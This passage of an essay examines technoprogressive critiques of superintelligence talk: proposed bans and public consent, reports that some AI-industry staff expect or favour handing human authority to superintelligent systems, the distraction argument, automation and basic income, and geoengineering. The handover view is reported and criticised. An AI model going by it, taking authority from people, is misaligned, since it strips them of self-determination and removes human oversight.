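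They could also use the value of openness to argue against Carrico. Voters can remove a government, and a parliament can repeal a tax, but if a superintelligence took control, later generations might have no way to undo it. People who left everything open might lose their future because they had failed to agree on how to protect it. Arendt's work gives this reply some support. Power as she understood it is fleeting, as Markell notes, but she thought people could make it last, and make the future less uncertain, by making and keeping promises to one another. A treaty is such a promise, and an agreement to prevent one disaster can preserve people's freedom to disagree about everything else.

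Yudkowsky's 2004 essay on "coherent extrapolated volition" addressed the question of who should steer the future. It proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and then act where those wishes agreed. Everyone's wishes would count, which is more generous than letting the programmers choose. But the machine would infer those wishes, and the programmers would decide how it did so. Nobody would have to argue or compromise with anyone else, so in Arendt's sense nobody would exercise any power.

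Cascio raised the same problem more bluntly at the summit, saying that talk of "friendly AI" would be meaningless if only "the few hundred of us in this room" decided what it meant. If the Singularity was as likely and as transformative as they believed, he thought it would be deeply unethical to bring it about without involving everyone it affected. Those people would have to be involved from the start, because democracy would not work as a "bolt-on addition at the end". He wanted to publish the software so that millions of people could examine and improve it, but admitted that he probably did not yet know how to make the Singularity democratic.

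Cascio had no such doubts about bans. He argued in 2004 that prohibition drives dangerous research into secret agencies and corporations, and that no country would risk falling behind a rival, regardless of any treaty. Although he criticized others for denying human choice, he had ruled out one important choice himself, an agreement between governments.

### Asking the public

On 22 October 2025 a coalition called for such a prohibition, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had organised the coalition's Statement on Superintelligence, which sought a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both a broad scientific consensus that developers would do it "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter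 65* reported over 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

The statement partly answers Carrico. Scientists could judge whether superintelligence was safe, but they could not lift the ban without public support. The ban would also exclude one event and leave people free to pursue many different futures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Prince Harry arguing for agreement in advance. "There is no second chance", he said, and the test of progress was "how wisely we steer".

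"Buy-in" suggests less than a decision, though, because people usually buy into a plan that somebody else has made. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalling that colleagues said, "We need to sell the public on AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) A company might satisfy the statement's second condition with effective advertising.

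The organisers' evidence of public opinion was a poll of Americans. According to Hardin, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and only 5 per cent supported the existing lack of it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because the 95 per cent may have included people with no opinion and people who wanted a regulated race. His colleague Anthony Aguirre said they had asked "humanity", though the poll was of Americans. A poll also records people's views before they have heard one another's reasons, so it cannot replace the deliberation that Arendt and Carrico had in mind.

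Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the statement counterproductive. According to Mowshowitz, Ball argued that an effective ban would require a global organisation with almost unchecked power, which would be worse than the problem. Tegmark answered that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws were far easier to put into practice. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, wanted people to establish publicly that they opposed a rush to superintelligence and then work out a policy. One of his readers doubted that any technology since fire had met the two conditions.

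Ball was right that a ban also raises the question of who decides, since whoever enforces it must choose which research to stop. But governments already restrict nuclear materials without a world government, so rules can be enforced without unchecked power.

In September 2026 two American legislators proposed a stricter version. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Senator Sanders of Vermont as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him saying that people in America and throughout the world must determine the future, which could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

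Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. A board of AI experts would advise the agency. The act's broad definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match human performance across many kinds of task, while the 2025 statement concerned systems that far surpass everyone at nearly everything.

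Unlike the statement, the bill does not require public buy-in. Its democratic authority would come from Congress, which has not passed it. People outside the United States would have a say only through their own governments, if those governments joined the international agreements the bill calls for. Still, Congress could later repeal even a "permanent" law. If superintelligence would be as hard to reverse as its opponents fear, a mistaken ban would be easier to correct than a mistaken decision to build it.

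### Handing over decisions

By November 2026 some people in the industry expected to lose this choice altogether. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who thought that a machine, with luck a benevolent one, would rule humanity permanently. He said he did not prefer this outcome, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence and he saw no other possibility once it arrived. In a lecture, Ball, who had since joined OpenAI, called this view the "silent consensus" of the industry. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes his explanation: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." Ball (2026) published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, speaking for himself rather than for the company.

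Carrico would have recognised the closed future in these accounts, but his explanation of it doesn't fit them. He thought people stop deliberating because they identify with an outcome, but Teslo's acquaintance did not want the outcome he expected. People can also give up on politics out of resignation, even when their own work makes the result they dislike more likely.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. The argument was that once AI could cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, it would be irrational to refuse, just as it would be irrational to keep driving once self-driving cars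 were safer. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trained its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

The comparison with driving works because nearly everyone in a car wants to arrive alive. People share no such aim when a government divides a health budget between cancer patients and disabled children, and better predictions would not give them one. The argument is therefore good for tasks whose purpose people agree on, but poor for deciding which purposes should come first.

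Amodei drew a similar line the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposed letting AI govern society, but distinguished this from letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him saying that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Cascio had told the summit in 2007 that in a democracy "efficiency is less important than participation". Axios stood by the report that Amodei disputed.

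Governing and completing tasks may be hard to separate. Mills cites a 2024 essay in which Amodei imagined, as one possibility, an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Someone could call that a task, but it is also much of what governments do. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people may soon not understand finance, politics or science, even if nobody formally hands control to AI. People could then still vote, but they could no longer discuss the issues in everyday language, as Arendt wanted.

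Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes its two principles: there should be "evolving limits" of this kind, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. He thought this was a way of saying there were no limits, which is too harsh, because a strict requirement to demonstrate safeguards could stop a dangerous project. But evolving limits can also rise, and neither principle specifies who would set them.

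## Inequality and the distraction argument

Technoprogressives also asked what people would neglect while governments argued, perhaps for years, over who should set limits on superintelligence. They thought talk of the Singularity hid distributive struggles, the political conflicts over who benefits from a change and who bears its costs and risks. The distraction argument is a narrower complaint that attention to speculative AI futures reduces attention to present harms, such as biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. It became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

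### Four ways to hide a conflict

The critics usually ran several complaints together. They describe four different mechanisms, and evidence for one need not support the others.

Talk of the Singularity might take attention and money away from other problems. In the posts that led up to *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?*, Carrico accused Singularitarians of hoping to "skew budgetary priorities from more urgent needs", which for him included neglected diseases, stronger international law and a basic income.

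The Singularity movement might offer a technical substitute for a political remedy. On the blog page headed *Syllabus for This Fall's "Homo Economicus"*, Carrico (2015) wrote that people who daydream about nanobots that prevent all illness are not working for access to healthcare. He recalled the writer Mike Davis's quip that the world's greatest miracle medicine is clean water.

Expecting universal plenty within twenty years might make a present loss, such as a factory closing, seem like a passing inconvenience. Carrico (2005), in *Live Long and Prosper*, mocked enthusiasts who told the poor that they would soon live like the princes of old, with big televisions and air conditioning. He compared this to twirling "a bright shiny object" in front of people to distract them from their lack of power.

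Finally, talk of the Singularity might lend prestige to people who already have power. Carrico thought that powerful interests could easily borrow Singularitarian ideas, even if they publicly disowned the movement. An executive who warns that his product could end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful and that governments should consult him.

| Mechanism | What would support it | What would count against it |
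|---|---|---|
| Taking attention and money | Funders or legislators cut work on present harms to make room for work on superintelligence | Both kinds of work grow, and neither grows more slowly because of the other |
| Offering a technical substitute | Officials drop a political remedy because they expect a technology to solve the problem | People who expect the technology support the remedy as well |
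| Making losses seem temporary | People who hear promises of abundance become less willing to help those who lose their jobs now | The promises leave their willingness unchanged, or increase it |
| Lending prestige | Executives gain influence over policy by warning about superintelligence | The warnings lead to rules that executives oppose |

The evidence on substitution is mixed. Some US senators wanted a later retirement age because futurologists had promised longer lives, which is close to what Carrico feared. But Hughes expected human-level AI and wanted redistribution too, and so did the transhumanists who suggested free, tax-funded genetic enhancement. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence counts against the claim about prestige, because fear of the technology led him to propose prison terms for people who build it. He attacked the power of the big technology companies in the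 same announcement, so he evidently did not have to choose between addressing superintelligence and addressing inequality.

### Headlines about extinction

It is easier to test whether warnings about extinction crowd out people's other worries. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. All were volunteers from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

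One group of participants read five headlines with short opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's present dangers or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

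The table shows how much the headlines about extinction changed the average rating, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
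| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about anything else, and in Study 1 they also made AI seem more capable of immediate harm. In every group in Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

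Only one result in the table supports the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the P value was 0.051, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The larger third study found no such drop, but it was not an exact repeat, because participants rated all the statements instead of one randomly chosen statement of each kind, and half of the Study 2 sample was British. Hoes and Gilardi report in their results that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more accurate than their title.

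The experiments also measured concern, which people do not have to ration. A person can rate two dangers at nine out of ten, but a parliament has limited sitting days and a foundation has limited money. Officials could therefore neglect present harms even while the public stayed worried about them. Reading five headlines once is also much less exposure than years of news coverage. The results still have some bearing on politics, since politicians have a reason to act on what worries voters.

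### Budgets and laws

According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, these experiments are evidence against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

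The best-known complaint of this kind came in 2023, when the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restate this and similar complaints as an argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, allows companies to steer debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
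2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts people from those harms.

They found little support for any part of the first premise. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries had dominated policy debates long before, usually by playing down risks. Companies also respond to present failures that embarrass them. Google, for example, took an image generator offline in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

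They also deny that attention is always zero-sum, citing evidence that public interest in AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, grew or held steady while concern about extinction rose. They accept that there is some competition between the two concerns. For example, someone worried about present harms may want developers to remove bias from training data, while someone worried about a machine escaping human control may think this useless.

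Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, but readers can check the paper's reasoning, and most of it is sound. Its weakness is that the first premise combines four claims, so refuting any one of them refutes the premise, whereas a critic needs only one of the four to be true, and only to some degree. Steady funding for AI ethics also does not rule out distraction, because the funding might otherwise have grown faster. Newsom's veto stopped the catastrophic-risk bill, but legislators had already spent much of a session on it.

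The charge is easier to support against particular people. *The Singularity Prophets*, an early 2020 essay in Current Affairs, quotes the investor Peter Thiel complaining that people spend "way too much time thinking about climate change" and too little on AI. He was openly asking people to shift their attention from one to the other. The essay also points out that computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a 300-page book on controlling AI, has only a handful of pages on algorithmic bias. But Russell's writing about one danger does not stop others from writing about another.

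To show distraction on a larger scale, researchers would need to count grants, staff and legislative hearings before and after 2023, and estimate what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Until someone does this, the claim that such talk diverts attention and money is plausible for some individuals but unproven for governments. Either way, investors have put far more money into building AI than anyone spends on preventing its present or possible future harms.

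### Automation without leisure

Income is a better test of the technoprogressive critique than algorithmic bias, because many people on both sides expect machines to take over much human work but disagree about who will get the proceeds. Carrico argued that earlier automation had already shown what happens when nobody settles this question politically.

1. Automation lets a company produce the same amount with fewer hours of work.
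2. The company can turn the saving into higher wages, shorter hours, lower prices or larger profits, and the government can tax part of it.
3. The result depends largely on workers' bargaining power and on tax law.
4. While American companies were automating, organised labour grew weaker and taxes became less progressive.
5. So the gains went mostly to people at the top, and the majority became less secure instead of gaining leisure.

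Carrico therefore objected to the phrase "tech stealing jobs". In August 2015 he criticised a journalist alarmed by the writer Barbara Ehrenreich's image of technology as a "job-eating maw". He replied that people with secure entitlements and bargaining power would have nothing to fear from the same machines. He blamed the political right for breaking the unions, and the Democratic Party for retreating from the ideals of the New Deal. Carrico thought that people who blame the machines will look for a technical solution instead of the decisions that caused the problem.

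Comparisons between countries support the third step. Germany uses more industrial robots per factory worker than the United States, but its after-tax incomes are much more equal. So machines alone do not determine how unequal a country becomes.

The argument is weaker if it treats technology and bargaining power as separate causes of inequality. Workers can demand more when they are hard to replace, and automation makes them easier to replace. A union has less leverage at a warehouse that could install robots next year than at one that could not. Automation, or the mere possibility of it, may therefore have caused some of the decline in organised labour.

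### Basic income and the social wage

Carrico's main remedy was a basic income, which he argued for most fully in *Live Long and Prosper*. He thought anyone who championed disruptive technology should also demand this income for every citizen, along with a lifelong grant for education and retraining. He didn't specify an amount or a tax to pay for it.

Besides relieving poverty, Carrico wanted a basic income to give citizens time for unpaid work that is useful to the public, such as making free creative work, checking the news media and discussing policy. He compared it to the postal service and roads that the founders of the United States built because they thought a continental democracy needed ways to spread information. He also distinguished the proposal from fantasies about a "post-scarcity nano-topia". Marshall Brain, a writer on automation, had called for a basic income to counter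 the concentration of income that automation was already causing, and Carrico thought technoprogressives should campaign for one immediately.

He saw no danger in some people accumulating "absurd fortunes", provided the money did not buy them authoritarian power and everyone else could still refuse bad terms. He admitted that regulation to spread the benefits might slow development and make some rich people wait longer for new medicine. But he could not see why their frustration mattered more than that of the much larger number of people who would have to wait without the regulation.

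Hughes reached a similar policy from a different prediction. At the 2007 Singularity Summit he said that once machines can do both physical and intellectual labour, little is left for people to do. Economists usually answer that markets create new jobs, but Hughes could think only of sex work, psychiatry and writing poetry, which he did not consider a real economy. He quoted Brain's forecast of 50 per cent unemployment by 2050 and a forecast of 60 per cent by 2030, which he attributed to the National Academy of Sciences. He called the second "probably way too optimistic", because people would resist long before then.

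Hughes wanted industrial countries to rethink how people study, earn a living and retire, and to draw a "general social wage" from what robots produce. A social wage is income or services that people receive as members of a society, whether or not they have a job. It was meant to benefit everyone, not only the owners of capital and a shrinking group of workers. He expected people to welcome a roboticized future if they had a stake in it, and to attack the robots if they did not.

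Carrico later came to distrust arguments like this one. In *A Neoliberalization of Basic Income Discourse?*, he noticed that many new supporters of a basic income presented it as the answer to unemployment caused by automation. He thought this excused the attacks on unions that had kept workers from sharing the gains. It also attracted people who wanted to abolish other welfare programmes, as the free-market economist Milton Friedman had. He even accused these supporters of a kind of distraction, because celebrating basic income in the abstract could draw attention away from campaigns to organise fast-food workers and raise the minimum wage.

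He proposed telling allies from opponents by asking supporters of a basic income whether someone who has already spent this month's payment still has a right to emergency treatment or a lawyer. Those who say yes want a basic income to supplement public services, while those who say no want it to replace them.

Carrico's preference for unions over forecasts of mass unemployment depends on employers continuing to need workers. A strike costs a company money because the work stops. If machines could do nearly all the work, a strike would cost the company almost nothing. People would lose most of their economic leverage and would have to rely on their votes to get a share through taxes, public ownership or a social wage. Hughes's proposal fits that situation better than collective bargaining, which is suited to partial automation.

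The case for a basic income does not depend on either forecast, as BIEN, an international network of basic income supporters, argues in *AI is speeding up the deadline for basic income*. BIEN warns that arguments from automation can distract people from the principle that a basic income gives everyone a foundation for a good life, whether the economy is growing or shrinking.

### The promise of abundance

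Superabundance, the third aim in Carrico's scheme of Superlative technology, is also an economic forecast. Its supporters expect competition to push prices down towards the cost of production. If machines do the work, including building more machines, that cost falls towards the price of energy and raw materials. Even a small share of such an economy would buy more than most people have now, so present disputes over shares would seem petty.

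The New Republic quotes Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, as predicting that "there will come a point where no job is needed" and claiming, "We won't have universal basic income. We'll have universal high income." He thought this would be "somewhat of a leveler". Sam Altman of OpenAI was more cautious in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would grow rich so quickly that it could consider policies that had never been possible.

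The arithmetic behind this reply is sound. Suppose the poorer half of a country receives 20 per cent of its income. If total income grows tenfold while their share falls to 5 per cent, they still receive two and a half times as much as before. Anyone who objects to that outcome must therefore object to inequality itself, or to what it lets rich people do.

But the example assumes that they keep 5 per cent. People who have neither wages nor investments receive nothing from growth unless someone gives it to them, and low prices do not help a person with no income. In 2007, Carrico made fun of the idea that "nanoabundance owned by the rich" would produce a gift society for everyone. The New Republic points out that nothing guarantees an equal distribution of the wealth, and that only a government can enact a universal basic income, which requires widespread political support.

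Machines also cannot increase the supply of everything. However cheap goods become, only so many houses can stand beside a particular park, and only one party can win an election. Richer people can outbid others for the houses and spend more on the election. Carrico would tolerate great fortunes only if they did not bring power over other people, and this condition therefore becomes harder to meet as the fortunes grow.

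Some company leaders accept that sharing wealth requires politics. LPE Project, a website on law and political economy, names Altman among the technology executives who champion a universal basic income. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that progressive taxation was the natural response to a very large but very unequal economy. He also said that he and Anthropic's other co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The tax is close to what Carrico had demanded, but a chief executive cannot enact it. The donors can fulfil their pledge without a legislature, but they decide who benefits and the public has no say.

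Musk's case is closer to the substitution that Carrico described. LPE Project observes that one could see his plans for AI in the American government as a pretext for shrinking the state and its safety net. If so, he was helping to cut programmes that share income now while promising that technology would provide more income later. This suggests a substitution, but it does not show that he would have left those programmes alone if he had expected less from AI.

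### Layoffs, hiring and profits in late 2026

In early December 2026, Goldman Sachs put American layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023 at 208,000. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that only about 1,200 of these came in October. Goldman strategist Sarah Dong found weak job markets in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. In August, Goldman had described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

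The total averages about 5,000 layoffs a month, while American employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. The total could also be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because investors prefer that explanation to falling sales, and another may replace people with software without announcing it. Faisal (2026) notes in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that the bank has not shown how it counts.

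Layoff figures also leave out people whom companies never hire. Faisal cites an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent below where it would otherwise have been. This effect is much larger than the one seen in layoff figures, but it concerns one age group in some occupations.

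Data centres have meanwhile created work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares the 208,000 layoffs with Goldman's estimate of 319,000 new construction jobs. The comparison shows that AI's effect on employment was not simply negative. However, it would be a mistake to subtract one number from the other, because a graphic designer in New York cannot easily become an electrician in Texas, and many construction jobs end when the building is finished.

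People who lose their jobs may suffer for some time. According to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026), displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a job, and those aged 35 and over do worst. This suggests that, for them at least, the losses are more than a brief stage on the way to abundance.

Present figures may also understate future job losses. In October 2026 Goldman economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace one in 11 workers. He found that companies had historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, so a recession could bring many of them at once (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). His estimate is a forecast, though, and even if it came true it would be far below the 60 per cent unemployment that Hughes had quoted for 2030.

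Leisure has not obviously increased either. Wilkins cites a report by ActivTrak, a company that monitors employees' computer use, which found that AI users worked 90 minutes a day longer than non-users. This fits Carrico's view that productivity does not automatically create free time. But the busiest employees may be the most likely to try AI, so AI may not have lengthened anyone's workday.

These numbers show that AI was already harming particular groups, especially young people looking for office work, before anyone had received a universal high income. None of them measures wages, union strength or the distribution of wealth, so they cannot confirm Carrico's explanation of who gains from automation. They also do not refute Musk's or Altman's predictions, which were about more capable machines.

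Profits are no better as a guide. AI developers run at the large losses that Nils Lehr noted, while their chip suppliers are very profitable. A developer's shareholders can grow richer even while it loses money, if other investors expect large profits later. A customer service agent can also lose her job to software that its maker sells below cost.

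## Climate change and the promise of a technical fix

Climate change is a good test of the critics' complaint that people use a hoped-for technology as a substitute for a political remedy. The technologies are specific enough to examine, and governments and companies publish their emissions targets, so there is usually a record when they relax one.

### Tillerson's engineering problem

Carrico took his main example from the oil industry. In June 2012 Rex Tillerson, then chief executive of Exxon Mobil, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. He accepted that carbon dioxide would warm the planet but doubted that anyone could predict by how much. Amor Mundi's *Exxon-Mobil's "Geo-Engineering" Discourse Is Just More Futurological Greenwashing* (2012) quotes him as saying, "It's an engineering problem and there will be an engineering solution." The following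 account of Carrico's objection draws on that post, an earlier article and the 2013 essay.

1. Limiting climate change means deciding who must give something up and who pays for the damage.
2. Someone who calls it an engineering problem leaves those decisions out.
3. If a solution is certain to arrive, nobody needs to accept the cost of cutting emissions now.
4. Delay is worth most to the firms that sell fossil fuels.
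5. The solutions people imagine are so large that only big corporations and armed forces could build them.
6. So the promise protects the polluters' profits today and puts the same kind of organisation in charge of the clean-up.

The third step depends on the word "certain", because someone who thinks an invention might help still has good reason to cut emissions in case it doesn't. Carrico therefore criticized the claim that a solution will "inevitably" appear.

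Carrico also misread his example. In the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Conversation with Rex W. Tillerson*, Tillerson said "It's an engineering problem, and it has engineering solutions" about adapting to a sea-level rise of four or six inches and to crops having to grow in new places. He did not propose geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. The last two steps therefore don't apply to him, because town councils and farmers can build sea walls and change crops, but the first four still do. When Tillerson said "we will adapt", Carrico asked who "we" were, since the millions of people who would have to leave low coasts and the many farmers who would lose their harvests don't have an oil company's resources.

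Tillerson made an argument about fairness, which Carrico left out. He said that billions of people were living in abject poverty, that many cooked over animal dung, and that cheaper fossil fuels would save millions of lives. A technoprogressive has to answer this argument as well as point out who profits from it. One answer is that poor people need energy, which doesn't have to come from oil, and that they are among those least able to protect themselves from floods and heat.

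Carrico's better criticism was that Tillerson trusted technology selectively. At the same event, Tillerson said there had been no fundamental breakthrough in batteries for electric cars. When the interviewer asked whether one was close, he answered, "No, I think we're not". He was confident that engineers could cope if the world's farmland moved, but not that they could soon build a battery that would compete with petrol. Exxon Mobil had been funding battery research at Stanford for almost ten years, so he was not simply ignoring the subject. But electric vehicles have since become so common that the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, lists them among the main reasons electricity demand is growing.

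### Carrico on geoengineering

Carrico linked geoengineering to the Singularity movement as well as to oil companies. The P2P Foundation's *The political critique of superlativism* summarises his view that transhumanists relied more and more on talk of existential risk and preferred geoengineering responses that favour established powers over democracy.

Carrico made his fullest case in Amor Mundi's *What Are People Really Talking About When They Talk About "Geo-Engineering"?* (April 2012), which argues that geoengineering is a way of talking and not a technique. The proposals, such as mirrors in orbit, tankers dumping iron into the sea and airships spraying particles into clouds, had little in common except their grandeur. People seldom applied the word to planting forests or painting roofs white, the only plausible examples anyone had carried out. They never applied it to fuel-efficiency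 standards or public transport, even where the combined effect might be as large. When critics refuted one proposal, enthusiasts still called geoengineering a necessary "Plan B". Carrico concluded that nobody could debate geoengineering, and that while people were talking about it they were not talking about regulation.

He also called it a second kind of climate denial, in which people accept the science but deny that democratic governments can deal with the problem. When the journalist Chris Mooney objected to this description, Carrico asked how people who had given up on governments expected anyone to fund, regulate and maintain such enormous projects. A list of questions on Amor Mundi (2011) also includes the question of why anyone would choose those who had profited most from climate change to take charge of solving it.

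Some of Carrico's allies shared his suspicion but drew a milder conclusion. In *Geoengineering and the New Climate Denialism*, Alex Steffen (2009) argued that people were using the idea of geoengineering dishonestly. He wanted to expose the politics first so that a real discussion of the problem could follow, whereas Carrico thought there was nothing to discuss.

### Cascio's reluctant case

Steffen published his essay on WorldChanging, an environmental website that Jamais Cascio had co-founded in 2003 (Wood, 2010, *Vital for futurists*). Two months later, Cascio called for research into geoengineering in a Wall Street Journal article, *It's Time to Cool the Planet* (Cascio, 2009). He described himself as a very reluctant advocate and wrote that geoengineering was "not a 'techno-fix'". He thought it was needed because governments had wasted time, but it could only hold temperatures down for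 a while, and countries would still have to eliminate fossil fuels quickly.

The method that scientists had studied most imitates a volcanic eruption. Roughly every year, aircraft or balloons would carry between two and 10 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it would form particles that reflect sunlight. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, global temperatures fell by half a degree Celsius. Cascio put the cost at a few billion dollars a year, although a year earlier he had written that it would "easily" cost tens of billions. He also warned that the particles could thin the ozone layer and disrupt monsoon rains, and that they would do nothing about the carbon dioxide that makes the oceans more acidic. If the spraying stopped abruptly, he wrote, temperatures would shoot up and briefly exceed the level they would have reached without it.

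These figures suggest an answer to Carrico's question about governments. Cutting emissions enough requires most large economies to act for decades, but one rich country could pay for the particles by itself, so someone can consistently expect emissions cuts to fail and spraying to happen. The question applies again once spraying has started, because some authority would then have to continue it through recessions, wars and changes of government, or wind it down slowly.

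Cascio (2008) also warned, in *Battlefield Earth*, that states might use geoengineering as a weapon, since a drought in a rival country would be hard to trace to any one project. He wanted transparent international bodies to run the research and share its costs and liability. He suggested that countries find ways to monitor and enforce a 1977 treaty against changing the environment for military purposes, and add satellites and sensors to make experiments harder to hide.

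The two men argued directly in August 2010 over Carrico's post *"Geo-Engineering" Is A Declaration of War That Doesn't Care About Democracy*. In his reply, Cascio (2010) asked Carrico to distinguish scientists from cheerleaders, and said that every geoengineering scientist he had spoken to insisted on aggressive cuts in emissions. He added that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, was studying how to govern the technology with an academy for developing countries and an environmental group. He called geoengineering a dilemma "where no answer is a good one", because even the best policies might now come too late to prevent mass deaths, mostly among people who had done least to cause the problem.

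Cascio also had some evidence against the claim that talk of geoengineering displaces talk of regulation. In an article for IEET that year, he reported on a public dialogue organised by Britain's Natural Environment Research Council. As participants learned more about geoengineering, they demanded more effort to cut emissions. A Royal Society survey found a similar effect, especially among climate sceptics, apparently because the idea struck people as so extreme. This is good evidence about members of the public who hear the drawbacks explained, but weak evidence about legislators or oil executives, who may find a "Plan B" convenient however extreme it is.

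### How people might judge a proposal

Cascio had drafted guidelines for such decisions in 2005, and IEET republished them in *Updating Geoethics* (2007). He proposed six principles for anything that might change planetary systems.

- Interconnectedness: a change to one system will affect others.
- Diversity: varied ecosystems recover better from shocks.
- Foresight: planners should think on the planet's timescale.
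- Integration: effects on human communities count.
- Expansion of options: later generations should have more choices and not fewer.
- Reversibility: people should be able to reconsider if something goes wrong.

Spraying sulphur does badly on the last of these, since stopping is dangerous. Cascio's suggestion of treating only the polar regions does better, because he thought operators could shut that down with little rebound in temperature. He modelled the list on medical ethics, whose first principle in his summary is autonomy, a person's right to make their own decisions, but none of the six corresponds to it. They can help an expert judge whether a project is wise, but they don't give the people it affects any right to refuse it. In later articles, Cascio does ask who sets the target temperature, who decides that a side effect is bad enough to stop, and whom a country can sue over a drought.

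Alameda, California, faced a small version of these questions in 2024, when University of Washington researchers began testing a machine that sprays a fine mist of light-reflecting particles. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reports that it would have been the first outdoor test of its kind in the United States, but the city council halted it. The researchers said the quantities were very small and that they had not designed the mist to alter clouds or local weather. Residents and the city raised concerns about possible health risks and a lack of transparency.

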